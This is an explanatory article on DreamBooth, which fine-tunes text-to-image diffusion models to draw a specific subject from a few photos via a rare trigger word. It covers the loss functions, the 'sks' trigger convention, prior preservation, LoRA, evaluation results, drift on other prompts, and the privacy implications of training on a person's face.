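# DreamBooth: teaching an image generator a person's face through a trigger word

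## How text-to-image models work, and why they cannot draw a private person

DreamBooth is a method for teaching an image generator to draw a particular person, animal or object. Ruiz, Li and colleagues introduced it in their 2022 paper *DreamBooth*. They took generators that could already draw a wide range of things from a written prompt and trained them a little further on three to five photos of a single subject, captioning each photo with a rare word. Using that word, called the trigger word, in a prompt then produced images of the same subject in new poses and places. The method works on human faces as it does on dogs or clocks, so someone with a few snapshots of an acquaintance can make a generator that draws that person on request.

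The general image generator is called the *base model*, the extra training that teaches it a person's face is *fine-tuning*, and the result is a *personalised model*. It is easiest to see what fine-tuning adds by first looking at what a base model can and cannot do with words alone.

### Learning to remove noise

Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and most of their successors are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. The neural network in such a model learns one task, estimating the random noise that developers have mixed into a training picture.

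Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, divided the road from clean picture to pure noise into 1,000 steps. At step $t$ the network receives the mixture $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is noise (one random draw for every value in the picture) and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0. On their schedule, step 500 mixes about 0.28 parts picture with 0.96 parts noise, and by step 1,000 the picture's share is under one part in a hundred. Text-to-image models add one more input, an encoding $c$ of the picture's caption. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the squared distance between the true noise and the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$, averaged over pictures, steps and noise draws:

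$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The version of the loss derived from theory gave each step a different weight. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and got much better pictures. On a standard set of small images, their score for distance from real photos (lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. In Ruiz and colleagues' version of the loss, the network estimates the clean picture instead of the noise. The two forms are interchangeable, since anyone who has the mixture and either the clean picture or the noise can work out the other.

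The program draws a new picture by running the process backwards. It starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts a fraction of that estimate, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats these steps until a clean picture remains.

Because the network is trained to minimize squared error, its best estimate when many pictures fit the noisy input and the caption is the average of those pictures. Early in the process, the input is nearly all noise, so the estimate is close to the average of everything the caption allows. The random draws then determine which particular picture emerges. Details the caption doesn't specify, including those of a face, therefore depend on chance and the training pictures.

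Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers and expand them again, then added and removed noise on the compressed version. The loss is the same, with the compressed picture in place of $x_0$. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most experiments on personalised models, came out of this work.

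### How a prompt steers the picture

In the loss, $c$ is the caption after it has been converted into vectors, and a prompt is converted the same way when somebody uses the finished model. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed dictionary. Each number is used to look up a long list of values, called the token's embedding, which was adjusted during training. A neural network called a text encoder then processes all the embeddings together and returns a set of vectors that also reflect context, so "bank" is represented differently in "river bank" and "savings bank".

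These vectors reach the picture through cross-attention. At every denoising step, each region of the half-finished picture yields a query $Q$, and each token's vector yields a key $K$ and a value $V$, all through multiplication with learned matrices. The formula in Rombach and colleagues is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well each region matches each token, $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Each region then receives a blend of the token values in those proportions. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) includes maps of these shares for each word in a prompt, which show the parts of the picture that "bear" and "bird" each influence. A trigger word has to affect the image through this same mechanism.

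Most generators also exaggerate the prompt's influence, using a technique introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). During training, the developers blank out the caption some of the time, so one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a caption. At each drawing step, the program computes both estimates and pushes past the captioned one, away from the uncaptioned one: $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. A larger $w$ gives pictures that fit the prompt more closely and vary less.

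Text-to-image systems have changed since 2022. *i1* (Zeng, Luo et al., 2026) reports that most leading systems now train with flow matching, which is closely related to the loss above, and that text encoders have moved from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to the encoder-decoder model T5 and then to full language models. Many systems have also replaced the separate cross-attention step with a single sequence in which text tokens and image tokens attend to one another. These systems still turn tokens into vectors that guide the image, and it is still possible to attach something new to a word.

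### Why a description gives a different face

Ruiz and colleagues illustrate the limits of text prompts with a photo of a yellow, retro-style alarm clock that has a white face and a yellow number three on the right. They included all these details in a prompt for Imagen and asked for a jungle background, but Imagen drew a different clock. The description was accurate, but it fits many possible clocks.

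In a fuller test, Gal and colleagues showed paid annotators four photos of an object and asked for a description from which an artist could recreate it. They collected ten descriptions per object, with a limit of either 12 or 30 words. A generator working from these descriptions got the prominent features right but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. With the longer descriptions, it also often left out a new setting included in the prompt, probably because the description crowded it out. People who ranked the results in a separate survey agreed with the automatic scores on both points.

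That model is old, and 30 words is not many. Zeng and colleagues train on paragraph-long captions and use benchmark prompts of up to 170 words, so a current generator can follow far more stated details. I doubt this closes the gap for faces.

Suppose a prompt fixed twenty independent yes-or-no features of a face. That gives about a million combinations, so each would still fit more than 7,000 of the world's eight billion people on average. Thirty-three such features could in principle single out one person, but "fairly wide-set eyes" is not a yes-or-no feature, and the generator renders it only roughly. People tell faces apart by small differences in proportion that everyday language has no words for.

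A name gets round this only if training has tied it to a particular face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) paired real names with similar invented ones. When the prompt includes "Jodie Foster", the model draws the actress. When it includes "Jolie Fuster", the model draws a plausible woman who does not exist, based on the age, sex and ethnicity the name suggests. It does the same with a private person's name.

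### The celebrity exception

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures of a person it takes before their name produces the right face in Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures are public. They counted the training pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and generated 1,000 images per name. To measure likeness, they used a face-recognition network, which turns a face into a list of numbers such that two photos of the same person give similar lists. Then they sorted the names by picture count and looked for the point where likeness jumps.

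In versions 1.1 and 1.5, the likeness score jumped at 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians; in version 2.1, it jumped at 527 and 369. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 trained on 2.3 billion captioned pictures, so 364 is about one picture in six million. The score was near 0 below the jump and reached 0.5 for the people with the most pictures. Fifteen people judged whether the generated faces resembled the real ones, and their judgments matched the threshold 82.5% of the time.

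These are estimates from existing models. Testing the threshold directly would require training a new model for each picture count, which Verma and colleagues estimate would cost about $10 million for a single subject. Their method also treats every picture as equally useful, but the case of Cacee Cobb suggests otherwise. She appears in 706 training pictures, well above the threshold, but is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her badly. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception in the other direction, because the model drew her well from only 172 pictures, but the researchers then found another 12,177 under the earlier spelling "Thandie".

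Alper and colleagues extended the comparison to 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages and to four models, two from the Stable Diffusion XL family and two from the Flux family. Likeness rose with page views in all four models, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. For the tenth of people with the fewest page views, a classifier could barely tell the real names from the invented ones, so having a Wikipedia page does not guarantee that a model can draw someone's face. The Flux models reproduced fewer faces than the Stable Diffusion XL models. For example, the likeness score for the actress Casey Wilson was above 0.37 in the Stable Diffusion XL models and below 0.07 in the Flux models.

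Users have guessed that Flux's developers removed names from the captions or had software rewrite them. Rewriting is common. Zeng and colleagues, for example, had a vision model write a new caption for every training picture, and a caption based only on the picture will often leave out the person's name. If rewriting is the reason, the celebrity exception may shrink as the practice spreads.

The face-recognition scores in both studies should be treated with some caution. When Alper and colleagues compared the automatic score with human judgments, the two correlated more strongly for white faces (0.74) than for Asian faces (0.36), and more strongly for men than for women.

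This limit applies when the prompt is only text. Several recent generators also accept a photo along with the prompt and copy the person in it, with no extra training. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026) lists FLUX.1 Kontext among the models that work from a reference picture, and *Z-Image* (2025) describes an editing model that moves a person from one photo into another scene or style. With these tools the user has to supply a photo each time, whereas fine-tuning stores the likeness in the model, where it remains even if the photos are deleted.

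### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The original DreamBooth method uses full fine-tuning, which resumes training with the same loss on a small set of new examples and lets every weight in the network change. Each subject therefore requires a separate model as large as the original.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the change small enough to pass around. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and it applies to any network that multiplies its inputs by large matrices of weights. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a correction, so that the layer uses

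$$W + BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ has $m$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. The correction has $r(m+n)$ trainable numbers, compared with $mn$ in the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

Hu and colleagues use the language model GPT-3 as their example. A layer in it can be 12,288 wide, and they report that a rank of one or two can be enough. A square matrix of that width has about 151 million weights, while a rank-1 correction to it has 24,576, about 6,000 times fewer. Using rank 4 and correcting only some of the matrices reduced the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user still needs the base model, but one copy works with any number of LoRA files, and the user can add, subtract, or scale each correction.

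In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), DreamBooth training with rank-1 LoRA changes only the query and value matrices in the cross-attention layers of a Stable Diffusion model, using about 100,000 numbers per face. At two bytes each, those numbers take up about 200 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

### What makes a photo of a face personal data

Personal data is, roughly, information about a living person who can be identified from it, either directly or by combining it with other information, though statutes add more exact tests. A clear photo of a face qualifies even without a name attached, because a friend can recognise the person and a stranger can use the kind of face-recognition network that Verma and colleagues used to match it to a named photo. Deleting the file name or caption therefore does little to make a portrait anonymous.

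On this account, the photos used for fine-tuning are personal data. The resulting LoRA file is harder to classify. It contains only the 100,000 numbers and no picture, but anyone who loads it into the right base model and types the trigger word can generate a face that friends and software would match to the person in the photos.

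## The original DreamBooth method: tying a subject to a rare word

A base model's vocabulary has no word for one particular dog or one particular private person. Ruiz and colleagues therefore choose a string of letters that means almost nothing to the base model and fine-tune the model until that string produces the subject. This is fairly easy to do with a handful of photos. It is harder to do without changing what the model generates for ordinary words, and much of the method deals with that problem.

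### One caption for every photo

The photos of the subject can be casual snapshots taken in any setting. Training requires a caption for each photo, and detailed captions take time to write, so Ruiz and colleagues give every photo the same one, such as "a [V] dog" for a dog. [V] is the trigger word, and "dog" is the class noun, the ordinary word for the subject's category. The user can type the class noun or let an image classifier choose it.

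This caption leaves out the sofa, the lighting and the dog's pose. Training can separate these from the dog only because they vary between photos while the dog stays the same. If every photo shows the same sofa, the model is likely to associate the trigger word with the sofa as well.

Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary English words such as "unique" or "special" made poor triggers. Fine-tuning has to detach such a word from its old meaning before it can attach the word to the subject. Random strings such as "xxy5syt00" often had much the same weaknesses, because the tokenizer, the software that splits a prompt into tokens, may break them into single letters and digits, which also have strong associations in the base model.

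DreamBooth builds its trigger word from rare entries in the tokenizer's dictionary. For Imagen, which reads prompts with a text encoder called T5-XXL, it samples at random from entries 5,000 to 10,000, using only those of three characters or fewer. It joins one to three of these entries and converts them back into text. The result is a short string of letters that the tokenizer turns back into the same rare tokens when a user types it.

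Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) point out in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* that Google published no code, so outsiders can't tell how the team defined a rare word or how well its triggers performed. Ruiz and colleagues also give no scores comparing different kinds of trigger word, and their case against common words rests on their own observation.

### The habit of typing "sks"

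Xavier Xiao wrote the earliest public implementation, which works with Stable Diffusion, and skipped the dictionary lookup. In the introduction to the code, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, Xiao explains that the trigger should be a fairly rare token and then adds, "For simplicity, here I just use a random word". Xiao wrote that word, "sks", directly into the program.

Later projects kept using "sks". Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code, kept it in its widely used version of DreamBooth, and Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani used it in their experiments because Hugging Face did. The official DreamBooth example from Keras, a machine-learning library, uses it with the newer Stable Diffusion 3. *Preserve and Personalize* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning with less drift, uses it for some of the methods it compares. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) uses it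 to stand for a drawing style for pictograms.

The word "sks" already had a meaning, however, because the SKS is a rifle. Ecosyste.ms' *XavierXiao/Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion issues and pull requests* lists an early complaint titled "'Sks' is a bad identifier. It's a gun." On Hugging Face, nlatina reported in *is sks the optimal initializer?* that guns turned up at random in images from DreamBooth models. The only other person in that discussion had not seen any.

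Better evidence comes from *DomainGallery* (Duan, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion's images for prompts with "sks" contained military elements such as a helmet. Duan and colleagues argue that this does little harm in a model of a single subject, because training fits the whole phrase "a [V] dog" so closely to the photos that the photos override the older associations, and because users don't ask a model of a dog for "a [V] cat".

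Their own project needed the trigger word to stand for an artist's style, for users to apply to cats, houses and anything else. When they changed the class noun, the military elements came back. They conclude that fine-tuning hides a word's older associations without removing them. Their remedy is an extra round of training beforehand, which pushes the model towards the same noise estimate for "a [V] dog" as for "a dog", so that the trigger word has no effect before the new training starts.

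The popularity of "sks" also means that it does little to protect the subject's privacy, because someone who finds a personalised model without its documentation has an obvious first guess at the trigger word.

### A loss with two terms

Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness by fine-tuning every layer of the model, including those that take in the encoded text. This caused two problems. The model gradually lost the ability to draw other members of the subject's class, so that "a dog" came to mean the dog in the photos. The researchers call this *language drift*, a term from research on language models. The model also tended to repeat the poses and viewpoints of the few training photos, especially after long training.

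Their answer to both is the prior preservation loss. Before fine-tuning begins, the untouched base model draws up to about 1,000 pictures from the plain prompt "a dog". Fine-tuning then uses these pictures alongside the photos of the subject, and the loss has one term for each set:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\ c) - x \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\, w_{t'}\,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'} x_{pr} + \sigma_{t'} \epsilon',\ c_{pr}) - x_{pr} \rVert^2\,\right]$$

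In the first term, $x$ is a photo of the subject and $c$ is the encoding of "a [V] dog". At step $t$, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the picture and how much of the noise $\epsilon$ go into the mix, and $w_t$ sets how much that step counts in the loss. This term is the ordinary diffusion loss, in the version where the network $\hat{x}_\theta$ estimates the clean picture, applied to a few photos with the same caption.

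The second term does the same for a picture $x_{pr}$ that the base model generated earlier, using separate noise $\epsilon'$ and step $t'$. Its caption encoding $c_{pr}$ comes from "a dog", without the trigger word. This term is small as long as the model still generates the same sort of pictures for "a dog" as it did before. The factor $\lambda$ weights the second term relative to the first, and Ruiz and colleagues set it to 1.

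Because the model generates the class pictures itself, the user doesn't have to collect photos of other dogs. The pictures also reproduce the base model's tendencies, good or bad. The loss term covers only the prompt "a dog". Prompts such as "a wolf" or "a puppy on a beach" don't appear in the loss, so their pictures stay the same only to the extent that the network processes those prompts much as it processes "a dog".

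With three to five photos, about 1,000 training steps gave good results. Ruiz and colleagues reported that training took about five minutes on a single chip, a Google TPUv4 for Imagen or an Nvidia A100 for Stable Diffusion. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani estimate that generating the class pictures doubles or triples the total time. A smaller set of class pictures also works, and a copy of the DreamBooth instructions on Hugging Face uses 200, with 800 training steps.

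Imagen needs one more round of fine-tuning. Its main network draws a picture only 64 pixels wide, and two further networks enlarge this to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. Without training on the subject, these networks add fine detail that the real subject doesn't have. The *Supplementary Material for DreamBooth* (2023) calls fine-tuning of the first enlarging network essential for most subjects. Ruiz and colleagues also cut the noise added during this training from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, because the usual amount blurred fine patterns. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture and has no enlarging networks, so fine-tuning its main network is enough.

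### Why the identity answers to the trigger word

The two terms are easier to understand in a toy example, which is an illustration and not a description of any real network. Suppose a model produces a single number, where 0 means "draws people as the base model does" and 1 means "draws the person in the photos". A prompt enters as two numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the output is

$$w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2$$

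The prompt "person" is $(1, 0)$ and "[V] person" is $(1, 1)$, so $c_2$ is the part the trigger word adds. Both weights start at zero, so every prompt initially gives an output of 0. The photos set a target of 1 for "[V] person".

Training on the trigger prompt alone requires only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which many pairs of weights satisfy. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 1, so the two weights grow equally and stop at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The output for "[V] person" is now 1, as intended, but the output for plain "person" has risen from 0 to 0.5, so half of the identity is now attached to the ordinary word. This happens because the photos were always paired with both words, so the training had no way to separate what belongs to the trigger from what belongs to "person".

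The class term supplies the missing information by setting a target of 0 for "person". This forces $w_1$ to 0, so $w_2$ has to be 1. The whole identity is then tied to the part of the prompt that only the trigger word adds.

If the two loss terms have equal weight and the training steps are small, the output for "person" rises to about 0.27 before falling back towards 0. At that peak, the output for "[V] person" is about 0.73. If training stops around then, the prompt "person" still produces part of the subject's identity.

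A third prompt, which appears nowhere in the training, has the encoding $(0.9, 0.3)$. It could be a phrase whose encoding mostly overlaps with "person" and shares a little with the trigger word.

| Prompt | Encoding | Before fine-tuning | Trigger term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "[V] person" | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a nearby prompt | (0.9, 0.3) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

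The class term halves the change in the output for this prompt, from 0.6 to 0.3. It holds the output steady only for the prompt "person", and the output still changes for any prompt that contains some of $c_2$.

The example also gives a second reason to choose a rare trigger. If the trigger were "special", every prompt containing that word would have a large $c_2$, and a request for "a special cake" would pull in some of the person's features. Few prompts contain a rare token, so few overlap with it strongly.

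A real model has hundreds of millions of weights or more, and its text encoder blends the words of a prompt together, so a prompt can't be reduced to two coordinates. Researchers have to measure how much an actual prompt overlaps with a trigger word.

### Thirty subjects, none of them a person

Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on photos of 30 subjects, which they took themselves or found on the photo site Unsplash. According to the supplement, 21 were objects, such as backpacks and sunglasses, and nine were live subjects, which it groups as pets; none were people.

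Each subject came with 25 prompts. For objects, 20 prompts placed the subject in a new setting and five changed a property such as its colour. For pets, ten placed the subject in a new setting, ten added an accessory or outfit and five changed a property. With four images per prompt, the test produced 3,000 images for each method.

Ruiz and colleagues score these images automatically in three ways. To measure likeness to the subject, they prefer a score based on DINO, a network trained on unlabelled pictures to tell individual images apart. DINO turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between the lists for generated images and those for real photos. A second likeness score does the same with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and so can miss differences that captions rarely mention, such as those between two yellow clocks. The third score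 uses CLIP to measure how well an image fits its prompt.

Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced. Textual Inversion adds a new word to the model's vocabulary, whose embedding starts as a copy of the one for an ordinary word such as "dog". It then trains that embedding with the usual diffusion loss for 3,000 to 5,000 steps so that the new word reproduces the subject as closely as possible. All other embeddings and the network's weights stay frozen.

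Textual Inversion cannot change the picture for any prompt that lacks the new word, because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But it has to express the subject as one point in a space built for the meanings of words, and Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani think that probably no point there captures a particular object's small details. DreamBooth can store those details in the network's weights, but the model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so training can change those pictures too.

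| | Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion | DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | DreamBooth on Imagen | Real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness (DINO) | 0.569 | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.774 |
| Likeness (CLIP) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.885 |
| Fit to prompt (CLIP) | 0.255 | 0.305 | 0.306 | – |

The last column gives the similarity between different real photos of the same subject, which is a practical ceiling for the other columns. On the DINO score, DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion closes about half the gap between Textual Inversion and that ceiling.

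The DINO and CLIP likeness scores correlate only weakly with people's preferences (0.32 and 0.27), so the direct comparison by people is stronger evidence. In that study, 72 people each answered 25 questions. For each question, they saw real photos of a subject and two images generated with Stable Diffusion, one using DreamBooth and one using Textual Inversion, and were asked which better reproduced the subject's identity. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. DreamBooth won 68% of the comparisons and Textual Inversion won 22%, with the rest undecided. In a parallel study of which image better fit the prompt, DreamBooth won 81% to 12%.

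The result is clear for backpacks and dogs but is weaker evidence about people, since someone who accepts a generated backpack as the same backpack may well reject a portrait over a small error in the face. The dog photos are the closest thing to human faces in the test, and Ruiz and colleagues report that dogs and cats are easier to learn than some other subjects.

Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani later ran DreamBooth on the same 30 subjects with a newer version of Stable Diffusion. They saved the model every 200 steps up to 800 and found that it worked best after 400 to 800 steps, depending on the subject. The published figure of 1,000 steps is therefore a rough guide, and the amount of overfitting it causes can vary widely with the photos used.

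### What the class noun contributes

In a smaller test, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen on five subjects, captioning the photos with the correct class noun, a wrong one picked at random, or no class noun. The DINO likeness was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with the wrong one and 0.303 with none.

The class noun gives the model a starting point for learning the subject. Trained on photos of a backpack with "can" as the class noun, the model sometimes drew cylindrical backpacks, mixing features of the real backpack and a can. Without any noun, it had trouble learning the subject at all, because it had to build up from a few photos what the word "backpack" would have supplied.

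The class noun also helps explain why three to five photos are enough. Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned a model on four frontal photos of a cat, then prompted it for views from behind, below and above. The model drew all three and preserved the cat's complicated fur pattern on the parts the photos had shown. The rest had to come from what the base model had learned about cats in general.

The same would hold for a person. A model fine-tuned on a few head-and-shoulders portraits will produce a full-length picture on request, but it makes up the body from what it has learned about people in general. The face may be accurate while everything below the collar is invented, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture which parts are accurate.

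The number of photos the method needs depends on how familiar the model is with that kind of subject. The supplement includes a test with one to five photos of a corgi and of a backpack. Two photos were enough to capture the corgi, and sometimes one was. The backpack, a rarer sort of object, needed at least three, and its DINO likeness score rose from 0.494 with one photo to 0.604 with four. The corgi's DINO scores exactly match the backpack's scores for fit to the prompt, so at least one of the two rows is a copying error and the corgi's numbers are unreliable. Faces are among the most common things in the base models' training pictures, so the number of photos needed for a person is probably closer to the corgi's than to the backpack's.

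### How much of the subject stays on the ordinary word

The toy example suggests that the class term should move the identity off the class noun, and Ruiz and colleagues tested this on Imagen with 15 of their subjects. For each subject, they fine-tuned one model with the prior preservation loss and one without it, then generated images of random members of the class without the trigger word in the prompt. They used DINO again to measure how similar these images were to real photos of the subject. A higher score means that the model's images of "a dog" have drifted further towards the one dog in the photos.

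| | With the loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic class images' likeness to the subject | 0.493 | 0.664 |
| Trigger-word images' likeness to the subject | 0.684 | 0.712 |
| Variety among images from one prompt | 0.391 | 0.371 |

Without the loss, images meant to show any dog scored 0.664, close to the 0.712 for images meant to show the particular dog. The comparison is rough, because the trigger-word images also put the subject in new settings and outfits, which lowers their score. Even so, the trigger word did little to separate the subject from its class. The supplement's example pictures also show this, with a model fine-tuned without the loss drawing the subject when the prompt was only "a dog", while the model with the loss drew a range of dogs.

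With the loss, the gap between the two kinds of image grew from about 0.05 to about 0.19. The images also varied slightly more, but likeness dropped a little in the trigger-word images.

The score of 0.493 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Any two dogs have somewhat similar DINO features, so generic dog images from an untouched Imagen would also score well above zero, but the paper's main text doesn't report that score. If it were 0.49, the loss would have removed essentially all the leakage. If it were 0.40, training without the loss would have raised the score by 0.264, and the loss would have undone only 0.171 of that, leaving more than a third of the drift. Both baselines are hypothetical, and the published table is consistent with either. The test supports the claim that the loss greatly reduces leakage into the class noun, but not that it stops the leakage.

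Comparing the personalised model with the pretrained one, the step missing here, is not difficult. *Preserve and Personalize*, for example, measures drift as the distance between the two models' outputs. Ruiz and colleagues also tested only the class noun, whereas later researchers tested prompts unrelated to the subject.

Early users of the public code also reported problems. One user titled a report on Xiao's implementation "'Collapse' of regularization image class in fine-tuned models", where the regularization images are the class pictures. Another report was titled "Bulldozing the latent space on the way to your token". These titles suggest that people who ran the method at home, on Stable Diffusion and with varying settings, noticed changes in what the model generated for ordinary words even with the class term in place, though titles are not measurements.

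Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani found that the loss can also make the class itself look worse with some subjects, and they show blurry, less realistic images for "a photo of cat". They propose dropping the loss and instead training the embedding of a new adjective for about 100 steps, so that it roughly captures the subject, then fine-tuning the network with that embedding frozen. The best results came after only 200 to 400 steps of fine-tuning, and the method beat DreamBooth on every metric they used.

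Those scores measure how well the images match the subject, so they can't show whether the class noun stays free of the subject's identity. Fewer updates may well leave less room for drift, but in the toy example, a model that learns only from the trigger prompt ties the identity to "person" as strongly as to the trigger, however early training stops.

### Failures, including copies of the photos

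Ruiz and colleagues describe three main ways in which the method fails. One is that the model sometimes produces the wrong setting, as it did when they asked for their subject in the International Space Station or on the moon. They suggest that the base model had not learned to depict such places well, or that the subject and the place rarely appeared together in its training pictures.

The setting sometimes changes the subject's appearance. A backpack changed colour when the prompt placed it in the Bolivian salt flats or on top of a blue fabric. People would count the colour as part of the backpack's identity, but here it depended on the rest of the prompt.

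The third failure is overfitting, in which the model generates images that closely resemble the training photos. Ruiz and colleagues observed it when the prompt described a setting similar to the one where they had photographed the subject, such as a forest. This happens partly because every photo has the same short caption, with no word for the background, so the model can learn the background only together with the subject. A prompt that mentions a similar background then matches the whole photo.

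Ruiz and colleagues treat near copies of training photos as a loss of variety, and for a picture of a backpack they are little more than that. If the subject is a person, a near copy can also reveal the room behind them, the clothes they wore and anyone else in the frame. The prior preservation loss reduces this copying. In their example images, the model reproduced the poses and surroundings of the reference photos much more often without it. They do not measure how often copies still occur with the loss, and attempts to extract training photos on purpose came later.

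A less dramatic problem is that some generated images show features the subject doesn't have. Ruiz and colleagues link this to how strongly the base model has learned the class and how large a change the prompt describes. If the subject is a real person, such an image would give them a scar, tattoo or facial feature they don't have.

### From pets to faces

The steps of the published method are the same for a person as for an animal or an object. The user replaces "dog" with "person" or "woman", and the base model makes the class pictures from a prompt such as "a person". The original experiments show that the method works for dogs, which have faces and individual markings, but the evidence for human faces comes from work by other people.

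Some of those people were hobbyists and artists. Joe Penna produced a version of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion, which SourcePulse's *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion by JoePenna* describes as a tool for training custom faces, objects and styles, mainly for filmmakers and digital artists. Other users worked on the hardware requirements. According to a report in Xiao's repository, listed by Ecosyste.ms, training could now fit into 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some gaming cards have, so making a personalised model no longer required a data-centre chip like the ones in the paper.

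Researchers soon treated faces as the main worry. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), a paper on protecting people's photos from this kind of training, targeted DreamBooth because its image quality had made it especially popular and the core of many applications.

Ruiz and colleagues described their project as a way to create images of "personal subjects (animals, objects)". In a short note on the impact on society, they warned that malicious people might use such images to mislead viewers, and said that other generative models and editing techniques have the same problem. The note does not cover the people who might appear in the images, or whether someone who has five photos of an acquaintance should need that person's agreement before training a model on the photos.

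## Ten fine-tuned models tested on prompts without the trigger

The prior preservation loss protects only one prompt without the trigger word, the class noun by itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model on five photos of a friend will probably expect it to handle all other prompts as it did before, too. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024).

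The ten models were copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each fine-tuned on one subject: a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bike and a car. Each model trained for 1,500 steps on about five photos. The training used the LoRA version of DreamBooth with the usual protection, a prior preservation loss with 200 class images.

The test prompts were 10,000 random entries from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that real users typed, such as "Homer Simpson as Thanos, cinematic, 4K". Most had nothing to do with the ten subjects. For each prompt, the base model and the fine-tuned model started from the same random noise, so the two pictures would be identical if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The researchers compared each pair with CLIP, which gives identical pictures a similarity of 1.

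Fine-tuning changed the picture for almost every prompt. The mildest changes affected only the colours or small details, while the most severe changed the content and composition completely, so that the picture no longer fitted the prompt. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and a fourth model, Sana, shifted their outputs in a similar way.

### Using the generator as a classifier

Two different pictures of a car can match the prompt "a car" equally well, so a changed picture doesn't show that a model has lost knowledge. Laria and colleagues tested for lost knowledge with a technique that turns a diffusion model into an image classifier.

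The technique takes a photo, say of a cat, and mixes in known noise. The network then estimates the noise several times, once with the caption "cat", once with "dog" and so on. The right caption tells the network what lies under the noise, so it usually gives the best estimate. For a photo $x$ and $N$ possible captions, the probability of caption $c_i$ is

$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\{-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_i)\rVert^2\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\{-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_j)\rVert^2\}}$$

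where $x_t$ is the photo with the noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and the average runs over several steps and noise draws. To take invented numbers, if the average error is 2.0 with "cat" and 2.7 with "dog", and those are the only choices, the photo is a cat with probability 0.67. The method needs no extra training, so a lower score after fine-tuning comes from a change in the model itself.

| Test set | Base model (% correct) | After DreamBooth (% correct) | Largest drop for one class (points) |
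|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 93.00 | 91.30 | 18.60 |
| Pets | 86.87 | 82.61 | 36.43 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 81.60 | 75.92 | 32.40 |
| Food | 71.09 | 65.48 | 56.00 |
| Flowers | 50.00 | 46.61 | 64.00 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 28.50 | 25.26 | 56.00 |
| Aircraft | 23.40 | 19.36 | 58.00 |

The DreamBooth column gives the average accuracy of the ten models, which fell on all seven test sets. On CIFAR10, the models classified about 28 fewer of the 500 test photos correctly on average. Full fine-tuning reduced accuracy more than LoRA did, to 69.86% on CIFAR10 and 61.50% on Food.

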